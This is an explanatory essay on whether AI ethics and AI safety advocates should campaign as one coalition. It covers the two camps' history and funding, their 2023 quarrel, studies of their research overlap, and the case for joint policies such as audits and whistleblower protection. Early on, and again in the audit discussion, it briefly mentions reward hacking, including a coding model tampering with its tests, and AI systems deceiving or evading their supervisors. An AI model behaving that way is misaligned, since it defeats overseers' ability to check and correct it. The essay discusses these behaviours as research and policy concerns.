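# Should AI ethics and AI safety advocates form a single coalition?

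## Who are the two camps, and what would a single coalition mean?

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who study how artificial intelligence can hurt people and press companies and governments to prevent it. People in AI ethics work mainly on who holds power over the technology and on present harms, which are those AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, lost work and injury to children. People in AI safety work mainly on catastrophic risk, the chance that misuse of advanced AI, or loss of control over it, leads to mass death, enormous damage or human extinction. Both want governments to restrain the AI industry, but they have distrusted each other for years. Whether they should campaign as one body, ally on one bill at a time or stay apart depends on what divides them and what joining would commit them to.

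### What each camp works on, and who pays for it

AI safety began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no academic post, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and his essays on machines that improve themselves drew many later researchers into the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the field's best-known illustration, a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre on the subject at Berkeley in 2016. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces this history and adds that until quite recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", in the words of the Montreal professor David Krueger.

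Also in 2016, a group of machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the philosophers' worry into an engineering agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025) list its five problems in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Reward hacking is a fair example. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and reinforcing whatever scores well. A system hacks its reward when it finds a way to raise the score without doing the job. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. This is a defect in a coding assistant, but safety researchers fear the same behaviour in a system capable enough to deceive the people who supervise it.

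Much of this research happens inside AI companies, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR. METR tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The non-profits depend heavily on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. The most prominent of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and Transformer's article. It is also Transformer's main funder. Besides technical work on making AI systems controllable, the camp favours safety tests before release and government oversight of the largest training runs. Some members want to pause development.

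AI ethics grew from older research on the social effects of algorithms. It has roots in critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field gained momentum when companies and public agencies began using AI systems and the systems caused visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018.

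A typical problem is automated hiring. An employer buys software that ranks applicants. The software has learned from years of decisions in which the firm favoured men, so it ranks women lower. A rejected applicant may never find out that a program made the choice. Researchers in AI ethics measure how the errors affect different groups, ask who should be held accountable for them, and sometimes conclude that the employer should not use such software at all. Their remedies include disclosure requirements, legal accountability, labour protections and a say for the people the systems affect.

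The largest recent pledge on this side comes from Humanity AI, an alliance of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. It has promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), published in May, describes the first pooled grants, which total $8 million, and another $10 million held for an open call. That call opened in September and was reserved for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts (Humanity AI, 2026). The $500 million cannot be compared directly with Coefficient's $205 million, because Coefficient had already made its grants, while Humanity AI's figure is a promise that also covers schools and museums.

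When an AI system malfunctions, safety researchers tend to suspect that engineers specified its objective badly, while ethics researchers tend to suspect the institutions and history that the system reproduces. Roytburg and Miller describe this contrast as control versus justice.

### How the quarrel became public in 2023

The hostility between the two camps predates the headlines about it. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that he had only recently learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) repeats the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers it exaggerated, but closer to the truth than one would wish.

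Four months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March with 31,810 signatures. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, an auditing system, liability for harm and public money for safety research. As evidence that AI endangers society, its first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the hazards of large language models and one of the best-known works in AI ethics.

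Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on the paper rejected the letter in a reply published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, and agreed that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. But they objected to "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds, and said the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Instead of a pause, they asked for laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". The same article identified Elon Musk's foundation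 as a major donor to the institute behind the letter.

The letter and the reply differ less over remedies than one might expect. Apart from the pause, most of what each requested would fit easily in one statute. The reply rejected both the letter's account of the danger and the people giving it.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The release also called it crucial to address the damage that AI was already doing, but the statement itself mentioned neither that damage nor any remedy.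 Häggström dates a surge of complaints from AI ethics advocates to these two documents. Some critics even suspected that the talk of extinction served to distract the public from present harms.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" no longer fit

Writers used to distinguish the camps by time frame, with AI ethics working on near-term issues and AI safety on long-term ones. Häggström wants to drop these terms because someone who expects transformative AI within a decade is not working on the long term in any ordinary sense. In 2020, the most respected forecast of transformative AI had a median about three decades away. By mid-2024, after rapid progress in generative AI, many estimates had fallen to under ten years.

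Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side, but his point about terminology holds even if the forecasts are wrong, because safety advocates believe them and so campaign out of fear for people now alive. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, so "near-term" misdescribes them too. They add that the word can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters the other side. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, published well before the quarrel of 2023, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the distinction blurred four separate dimensions on which researchers' priorities differ.

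It is better to distinguish the two camps by the kind of harm each starts from. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that ethics papers deal with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate what growing capabilities will make possible. Ethics advocates argue from records of harm and safety advocates from forecasts, regardless of when the harm occurs.

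"Ethics" and "safety" are also imperfect labels. Effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy, and a biased policing tool is a safety problem for the person jailed because of it. If "AI safety" meant preventing any harm from AI, it would include the ethics camp. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition in tension with how safety researchers and their organisations think and talk about their field.

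Bristow and colleagues go further and call the two-camp picture a false binary. Their main argument is that people combine their opinions about AI in ways that match neither stereotype. These include opinions on whether recent progress is real, whether company power threatens democracy, and whether openly released models are dangerous. There are also more than two groups. Open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and accelerationists, who want AI built faster and with less regulation, all have positions of their own, and the left and the right each include people who believe in uncontrollable AI and people who don't.

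Who sides with whom also depends on the question. Häggström recalls a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens human existence. Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun against two safety advocates. The teams would probably have been different if the debate had been about regulating AI companies.

Still, the labels mean something. Bristow and colleagues think the most basic disagreement is about probability. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. This leads to disputes over urgency, money, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The two groups also differ in values, since safety work tends to prioritize the greatest number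 of people, including future generations, and ethics work those who carry the heaviest burdens now. They trained in different disciplines, and Roytburg and Miller found that they seldom write papers together. Any joint campaign would therefore include many members who doubt that their partners' central danger exists. Political allies often work together despite disagreements that large, but how much they have to settle beforehand depends on how closely they join.

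### Four degrees of joining

Häggström ends his essay by calling on AI ethicists and AI safety researchers to unite, but he does not say what form this would take. "Unite" could refer to at least four arrangements, so a supporter thinking of a joint letter can easily end up arguing with an opponent who has a joint organisation in mind.

Suppose a state legislator proposes a bill requiring AI companies to hire outside auditors. Safety groups would want the auditors to test frontier models for abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. Ethics groups would want them to check for discrimination in the software that screens job applicants and tenants, and to publish the results.

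In the least demanding arrangement, each camp backs its own audit bill and agrees not to attack the other's. When the frontier bill reaches committee, ethics groups do not endorse it, but they do not testify that it is a distraction, and safety groups treat the hiring bill the same way. Nobody has to change their opinions, and researchers can still publish papers that contradict the other camp, as long as their organisations do not use those papers to defeat its bill. Industry lobbyists lose the chance to quote one set of critics against the other.

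In an issue alliance, the camps cooperate on one bill or demand, with no commitment beyond it. Here the legislator puts both kinds of audit into a single bill, and both camps campaign for it until the governor signs or vetoes it. The difficulty comes when the industry offers to accept the frontier audits if the hiring audits are dropped, because safety groups are free to take the offer and ethics groups are free to oppose what remains. In October 2023, months after its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute entered such an alliance with Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group. Their joint open letter supported three US policies meant to address both current and future harms. Bristow and colleagues recommend such "broad church" efforts, and their examples include open letters on deepfakes and on legal protection for independent testers of AI. Most of their other advice, such as publicly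 admitting when the opposing side has a point, requires no alliance.

A single coalition lasts beyond the audit bill and has a shared programme, shared messages and joint decisions. A committee from both camps now decides whether to accept the industry's offer, and safety groups that would gladly have accepted it must abide by that decision. The bill becomes one item among several, and the members have to agree on whether to focus the advertisements for it on discrimination, extinction or both. The Pro-Human AI Coalition comes close to this form. It includes more than 50 organisations, its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and its members work together on policy and messaging. That joint work doesn't show whether they would turn down a good deal for one another's sake.

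In a merger, the partners become one organisation with one budget and one board. It drafts the audit bill, and its staff might examine the same hiring system for bias and for attempts to deceive its testers. No partner can walk out over a compromise, but the bill also loses an independent critic. Whole fields can merge too, by sharing their training, journals and conferences. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has taken a step in that direction with an annual conference that draws both technical safety researchers and the ethics community. Bo and colleagues recruited most of the 93 researchers they surveyed there for that reason. But a shared conference is far from a shared field, since people can attend the same meeting for years and talk past each other, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out. They doubt that joining the two communities, or their worldviews, is feasible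 or even desirable, because separate lines of inquiry may find things that a forced synthesis would miss. They recommend joint work on problems that both fields already share.

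## How far apart are the two camps in their research?

To measure the distance between the camps, Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at whether authors in one field discuss the positions of the other. Both pairs found a wide gap, although some of their most striking figures exaggerate it. They also found that the two fields study many of the same problems, which matters to anyone hoping for an alliance on a particular bill.

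### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, AI ethics and AI security, held between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to discard those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

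Roytburg and Miller built a co-authorship network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. The network's homophily, the share of links that join two authors from the same camp, was 83.1%. The camps are similar in size, so homophily would be about 50% if researchers picked their co-authors at random.

Part of this result follows from the method. Authors are labelled by the keywords in their papers, so a joint paper makes its co-authors more likely to share a label, and two people who have written all their papers together always do. Roytburg and Miller also report that 51% of the 4,564 authors had keywords from both lists and counted as mixed, an overlap the 83.1% doesn't show. But their separate figures for safety authors (73.5% of collaborations within the camp) and ethics authors (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1%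 if everyone belongs to one camp or the other, so the researchers seem to have assigned each mixed author to one camp.

Keywords are also a rough way to tell the camps apart. "Hate speech" is on the ethics list, yet the language model's instructions included a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. Two teams doing nearly the same work could therefore be placed in different camps. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers, the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. Filtering the papers with the language model corrected much of this error, and two human annotators each agreed with more than 90% of a sample of its decisions. But the model was used only to decide which papers to keep, and the keywords still determined the camp. Many of the "safety" authors work on ordinary robustness and may have no opinion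 about human extinction.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking people in one camp to people in the other. The best-connected 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of these chains. (The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few people. Yet when they shuffled the camp labels at random, the top 5% still appeared in 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in the network, and very little comes from the divide between the camps. Their conclusion has better support from another test, in which removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%.

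The gap between the camps is less stark when measured by the distance between individual authors. A chain of up to five steps connects 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, compared with the 21.5% expected if camp labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so two randomly chosen ethics authors are slightly less likely to be connected this closely than an ethics author and a safety author. At seven steps, the difference between within-camp and cross-camp pairs is no longer statistically significant.

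Co-authorship is also different from political alliance. People who write a paper together may still disagree about a bill, and the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice needed no joint research for their open letter of 2023. Nor does the co-authorship network show why researchers stay apart. Roytburg and Miller blame social and institutional barriers more than intellectual ones, since the two fields study such similar subjects. Bo and colleagues asked researchers directly and found that those with technical backgrounds collaborate across disciplines less often than others. Some of the gap may be the usual distance between computer scientists and social scientists, which would exist even without a dispute over catastrophic risk.

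### How often authors address the other camp

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the divide. In radical confrontation, authors mainly try to discredit the other side. Disengagement means refusing to discuss the other side's arguments or withdrawing from the discussion. In compartmentalized coexistence, the camps share conferences or topics but pursue separate agendas and acknowledge each other only in passing. Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements openly, including those nobody can resolve, while looking for work the two sides can do together.

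An ethics researcher writing about audits of AI systems could take any of four approaches to safety. If she is confrontational, she may argue that safety tests are advertising for the companies. If she is disengaged, she leaves safety tests out. If she aims for coexistence, she might add a section on catastrophic risk after the one on discrimination, without examining how the two kinds of audit affect each other. If she aims to bridge the camps, she would work out where the two kinds of audit conflict and propose one that serves both purposes.

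To count the papers in each mode, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, give each of the 3,555 papers they studied two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, whether it supports or criticizes them. The integration score measures how far it combines both fields' concerns in one framework. The two scores together determine the paper's mode.

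| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. The score doesn't distinguish refusing to engage with the other camp from simply not discussing it, and most papers in any field have no reason to discuss a neighboring field. Under the model's instructions, even an ethics paper about alignment should get the lowest engagement score unless it addresses safety research as a field.

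The choice of papers also makes the two camps look further apart. The ethics half is everything published at the FAccT and AIES conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined the papers from an earlier review with publications by individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Google Research. The safety half includes *Consistency Models*, a 2023 paper on a faster way to generate images, which they filed under malicious deepfakes. It doesn't mention AI ethics, but that hardly shows a rejection of the field.

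The camps differ more in the other 163 papers. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, while safety researchers wrote 38 of the 59 bridging papers and 48 of the 72 coexistence papers. So safety researchers seem friendlier, at least in formal publications. But much of their debate takes place on forums such as LessWrong, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out, so a safety researcher's attack on AI ethics is less likely to appear in the data. The scoring may also count some serious criticism as confrontation, because a careful critique that stays within its own field's framework scores high on engagement and low on integration, just as a polemic does. A paper can get the same scores if its authors share the other field's concerns but reject its methods.

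The model also makes mistakes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared its scores with human judgments on 272 papers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. That agreement is respectable, but the groups of interest are tiny. If just 1% of the papers labeled disengaged were mislabeled, that would be 34 papers, more than the whole confrontation group. It is safer to conclude that open hostility is rare in published research than to rely on the exact split.

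### Which problems the camps share

Researchers can work on the same problem without mentioning each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies typical of each field and assigned each paper up to three of each. In disengaged safety papers, 28% of the assigned categories came from the ethics list, and in disengaged ethics papers, 17% came from the safety list. Nobody independently checked these assignments. The two fields' wording has also become more similar over the years, with safety papers shifting more than ethics papers. They caution that some of this convergence may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike.

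The main concerns the two fields share are opaque models, unreliable tests and inadequate governance, but their researchers often want different things from the same remedy. When a model is opaque, ethics researchers want a rejected loan applicant to get an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers want to understand the model's internal workings well enough to monitor and control it. On governance, ethics researchers tend to ask who is liable for harm, and safety researchers tend to ask whether the system stays reliable throughout its use. Some topics belong almost entirely to one field, such as the use of algorithms to manage workers in ethics and AI systems that improve themselves in safety.

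The two fields come closest on testing. About three quarters of the 163 papers deal with what evidence a safety claim needs, and the share is almost the same in both camps. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure, and safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". Both groups are raising the same problem, that a test may not measure what it is supposed to, and a law requiring tests before release would need to address it.

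The two camps disagree more about openly released models. Safety researchers worry that anyone could misuse them, while ethics researchers also ask who controls AI and who can afford it if the models stay closed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this as a dispute over how much central control is justified. Remedies can also conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups.

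Authors who engage with the other field rarely deny that its problems are real. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used language models to code the positions taken in the 163 papers on particular risks and remedies. The authors endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, endorsed it with qualifications in 26%, and contested it in only 1.4%. Catastrophic risk is partly an exception, since about 44% of the bridging papers and of the confrontational ones discuss how to describe it and how much priority it deserves. This leaves more room for agreement than the exchanges of 2023 suggest, though authors willing to discuss the other field in a research paper are probably not typical of their camps.

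### Whether to join the fields or share the problems

Roytburg and Miller want to unite the fields. They propose joint benchmarks, such as a single test that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat demographic groups fairly. They also want conferences with mixed review panels, and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. They suggest that each field borrow the other's methods. Auditors looking for bias could use safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings. Safety researchers who want AI to follow "human values" could use participatory design, in which the people a system affects help decide how it should behave.

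Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer work on shared problems to a merger, partly for practical reasons. Connecting the communities would require sociological and anthropological research that they did not do, and the papers they collected contain little about funding, lobbying or moral philosophy. They expect joint work on a problem to eventually bring the people closer anyway. They acknowledge that bridging the camps might weaken AI governance in some situations, and that confrontation or separate work might then be more useful.

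Neither pair has tested its proposal, and the evidence fits both. If institutions keep the researchers apart, as Roytburg and Miller believe, joint conferences should help. If the camps disagree about how much control over AI is justified, joint conferences won't settle the disagreement. Working on a shared problem such as unreliable testing would require less of both sides, and it could support an issue alliance even if the fields never merge.

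Of the 38 safety papers in the bridging group, 13 deal with public oversight, including independent audits and incident reports. Only 1 of the 21 ethics papers in that group does, compared with 7 of the 26 ethics papers in the confrontation group. The numbers are small, but they suggest that safety groups campaigning for an audit law would need to seek allies among ethics researchers who have criticised them in print.

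## What is the case for joining forces?

Gideon Futerman, whose field was solar geoengineering (proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight), thinks AI ethics and AI safety advocates should campaign together because they face the same opponents. In *We are fighting a shared battle*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 March 2023, six days before the date on the pause letter, he calls for a "big tent" that would campaign through newspapers, courts, protests and political parties. He wants something much closer to a single coalition than to an alliance on one bill, though he doesn't want the camps to merge or drop their existing work.

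Futerman mainly argues that present harms and catastrophic risk have a common source. Supporters of cooperation also argue that the two camps want similar laws, that neither can match the industry's lobbying on its own, and that each has a kind of credibility the other lacks.

### One source for both kinds of harm

Futerman argues that dangerous AI isn't inevitable, because companies choose to build more powerful systems and other people choose to use them. If both groups stopped, so would the harm. He holds a very few companies responsible, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, because they make decisions that affect much of humanity with almost no oversight and little political opposition. If their unchecked power causes both the harms that concern ethics advocates and those that concern safety advocates, then curbing it should reduce both, and campaigners needn't agree on which is worse.

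Futerman tests this on two pictures of AI. In the first, language models are "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding them, and companies are handing decisions to incompetent machines while using promises of a glorious future to excuse the damage. In the second, the models are close to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans, and the companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases, he wants to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype and put the companies under public scrutiny. He suggests measures including control over computing power, competition law, liability for harmful outputs and support for copyright suits.

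The claim that a few companies are to blame fits some present harms well. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group on the ethics side, has investigated the spread of data centres, the conditions of workers who train AI, and chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) reports that in recent German and Swiss elections these safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. These problems come from the companies that build large models, or from their demand for labour and computing power.

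The claim fits other harms badly. A small vendor could build biased hiring software without a frontier model, and a halt to research at OpenAI would leave that software running. The same is true of much of the software that police forces and welfare offices use.

Not all of Futerman's restraints work on both problems. A cap on the computing power used for training would slow the most capable models but do little about the hiring software. The camps could even disagree over competition law. Breaking up a dominant company would spread power more widely, as many ethics advocates want, but it might also leave more companies racing to build the same dangerous system. Both camps can more easily support liability and copyright suits, which can compensate people now and make reckless development more expensive. The common source is therefore a good reason to campaign together against the largest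 developers, but a weaker reason for a joint programme on everything AI does.

Governments may also be driving the race. Commenting on Futerman's post, keller_scholl noted that governments had been willing to block the technologies Futerman cited as halted, such as genetically modified crops and geoengineering. The United States and China treat AI as a core national interest, and keller_scholl doubted that two superpowers had ever given up a militarily useful technology while tensions between them were rising. Futerman answered that the regulation of biological weapons might be a precedent. He added that private companies, not armies, were building the large general-purpose models, and that neither government was likely to tolerate private challengers to its power. But a government that wants to control AI companies may still want them to go faster, so a coalition that targets only the companies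 could miss part of what drives the race.

### What if catastrophe is unlikely?

David Mathers raised a more basic objection in the comments. If language models are stochastic parrots and superintelligence is far off, the expected harm from AI is much smaller, and its benefits are more likely to outweigh it. He pointed out that wind farms hurt wildlife, but that doesn't make them bad overall. Similarly, showing that AI companies do some damage isn't enough to justify opposing them outright.

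Simple arithmetic makes the dispute clearer. Let B be the benefits of further AI development, H the present harms, p the probability of a catastrophe and C its cost. A person who weighs costs against benefits should oppose development overall if

H + (p × C) > B.

If AI has more than a tiny chance of causing human extinction, its expected harms exceed its benefits almost regardless of how large the present harms are. If that chance is close to zero, the present harms alone have to exceed the benefits, and someone who rejects the catastrophic forecasts may well think they don't. The shared aim of stopping the companies would then depend on the forecasts that the two camps disagree about.

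Futerman replied that even unintelligent systems could cause an existential catastrophe, for example if a government connected them to the command of nuclear weapons. He doubted that the difference in expected harm amounted to orders of magnitude, and thought it depended heavily on one's ethical views. He also observed that the ethics camp was, in practice, more hostile to AI development than the safety camp, the opposite of what Mathers's argument would suggest. He said he was addressing people who already considered the risks of the current path too high, and he thought their reason for this no longer mattered very much.

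Mathers was not persuaded. He said the nuclear example calls for a targeted rule about nuclear command, whereas a belief that superintelligence is near calls for action against any such system, whatever its purpose. He also denied that the ethics camp's hostility proved anything about the size of the harm, because people often condemn a moderate harm as passionately as an enormous one.

Futerman's last reply is his best, but it narrows his claim. It shows only that people who already oppose the companies can work together, and it gives undecided legislators or voters no reason to join them. People's reasons for opposing the companies also affect what they demand. Someone who fears extinction may want all frontier training to stop, while someone who fears faulty decisions about benefits may want only certain uses banned.

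Many ethics advocates could answer differently, because they reject Mathers's arithmetic altogether. Loi and colleagues favour a rights-based approach in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. On that view, a welfare agency acts impermissibly if it wrongly cuts off a claimant because of faulty software, however much the software helps everyone else. This is a strong argument against that use of AI, but it doesn't obviously justify halting research at the company that made the underlying model.

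The objection is much weaker against modest demands. Requiring a company to let outsiders inspect its systems doesn't deprive the public of most of the benefits of AI, so a person could favour it whether they think p is 20% or practically zero.

### Which remedies both camps could support

The 2023 pause letter and DAIR's reply already made some overlapping demands, but each camp would draft the details differently. The table compares what each camp's advocates would typically want from five provisions.

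| Provision | What AI ethics gains | What AI safety gains | Where their versions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Evidence of discrimination and other rights violations | Evidence of dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour | Systems used in sensitive decisions, or frontier models before release |
| Incident reports | A public record of people harmed | Early warning of failures that could grow worse | Injuries to individuals, or near misses inside laboratories as well |
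| Whistleblower protection | Workers can expose abuses and broken laws | Workers can expose concealed dangers | Whether contractors count, and whether a serious risk is enough without a violation |
| Liability | Compensation for victims and pressure to fix products | A financial reason to be careful before release | Easier claims for ordinary victims, or duties that apply before any damage |
| Disclosure of data and design | A check on bias and on the use of other people's work | A check on hazardous training material and safety claims | Publication, or access for regulators only where details could help attackers |

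Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest policy for the two groups to share. Suppose one engineer discovers that her company hid evidence of racial bias in a tenant-screening product, and another discovers that it hid a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. One clause can protect both from dismissal without weakening the protection for either. Drafters would still have to decide whether it covers reports of dangers that involve no violation of existing law, since safety advocates worry about damage that hasn't happened yet.

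Ethics and safety advocates may find it harder to agree on liability. Courts usually award damages after an injury, which suits a tenant rejected by an algorithm, but nobody could collect compensation after human extinction. Safety advocates therefore have reason to want duties that apply before an AI system is released, such as a requirement to take reasonable care or carry insurance. Ethics advocates might accept those duties but also insist on help for people who can't prove how a secret algorithm treated them.

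Audits pose the most difficult choice because inspectors have limited time and must decide what to test. AlgorithmWatch is developing tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, which examine how a system may affect people's rights and include input from a diverse range of people. Testing whether a model can evade its supervisors requires different expertise and usually a different kind of access. One law can require both, but a law with "audit" in its title won't necessarily do so. Designing an audit that serves both camps would be an example of critical bridging.

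### Whether there is strength in numbers

Futerman saw the spring of 2023 as a rare moment of public attention to AI, and he feared that ethics and safety advocates would waste it by mocking each other. Technology enthusiasts were already campaigning to accelerate AI, remove its safeguards and release everything openly, and some saw little difference between the two camps. He concluded that the camps needed all the support they could get.

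Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had made a similar argument for researchers two years earlier, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They warned that policymakers who watch experts quarrel may come to treat them as rival interest groups. They also thought time was short, because AI policy was still flexible but the public's and politicians' ways of thinking about it would harden, and groups with less beneficial aims might organise faster.

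Few people in either camp would deny that the largest technology companies can outspend them. It's less certain that a coalition would have the combined strength of both camps. Suppose 40% of a legislature would vote for a bill on frontier models and 40% for a bill on discrimination, so neither would pass, and the sponsors combine them. If members vote for the combined bill only when they like both halves, its support will be between zero and 40%. If supporters of each half accept the other half to get their own, its support will be between 40% and 80%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Combining the bills can therefore win a majority for both or leave them with less support than each had alone, depending on how many members would tolerate the half they didn't ask for.

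*Keep the Coalition Large*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also calls for the widest possible coalition, but with a single demand, a ban on superintelligence. To keep the coalition wide, it would attach no other AI issue, so members could disagree about AI art, drone warfare and self-driving cars. As a precedent, it cites the Cold War, when East and West regarded each other as terrible threats but still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. Ethics advocates would be welcome, but they would have to pursue their own demands elsewhere. Futerman's coalition allows a longer list of demands, which gives ethics advocates more reason to join and perhaps gives other people a reason to stay out.

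History offers some support for cooperation, though not much for a broad programme. Stix and Maas describe three cases:

- In the early 2000s, disagreements among nanotechnology researchers came to a head in a public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. The debate left a crude caricature of the field, and Stix and Maas see a missed opportunity to press together for responsible development.
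- In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different sources. Their openness has been credited with stimulating public interest and informing policymakers.
- In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists joined to oppose missile defence systems, which they thought would upset nuclear deterrence. They kept up a high level of agreement on concrete policy goals, won over key US officials and built links with Soviet scientists. This helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

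Three chosen cases can't show that united communities usually win, and Stix and Maas take it as a working assumption that a united front has more influence. In both of their successful cases, experts agreed on a fairly specific problem, which makes the cases better models for an issue alliance than for a single coalition. Futerman's own example complicates the argument from numbers, because he says that coalitions considerably smaller and poorer than the one he proposes have held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade. If so, size may matter less than having a clear target or facing an opponent with little money at stake.

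### What each camp could lend the other

Futerman thinks ethics advocates were right to identify corporate power as the central problem, and were better than safety advocates at countering hype. He suggests that safety advocates may even have sped up AI development. In his view, though, they could add urgency, since the prospect of catastrophe seems to move the public, and they are used to preparing for systems very different from today's. He also credits safety researchers with methods that have made current products behave better, such as training models on human ratings of their answers.

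Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described a similar exchange in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. People who worry about advanced AI should study today's policies and collaborations, because these could greatly affect what happens later. People who work on immediate problems could use the first group's forecasts and contingency plans. For example, a city buying an automated benefits system could ask what would happen if the supplier switched to a much more capable model halfway through the contract.

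Politically, the most valuable thing the two camps could give each other may be credibility. Baum (2018) noted in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers and most AI researchers cared far more about existing systems, and that some researchers avoided discussing advanced AI for fear of losing respectability. The harms that ethics advocates had documented would have helped safety advocates be taken seriously. That benefit is probably smaller now that many prominent people have signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Their signatures could make officials pay attention to AI in general, including its present harms.

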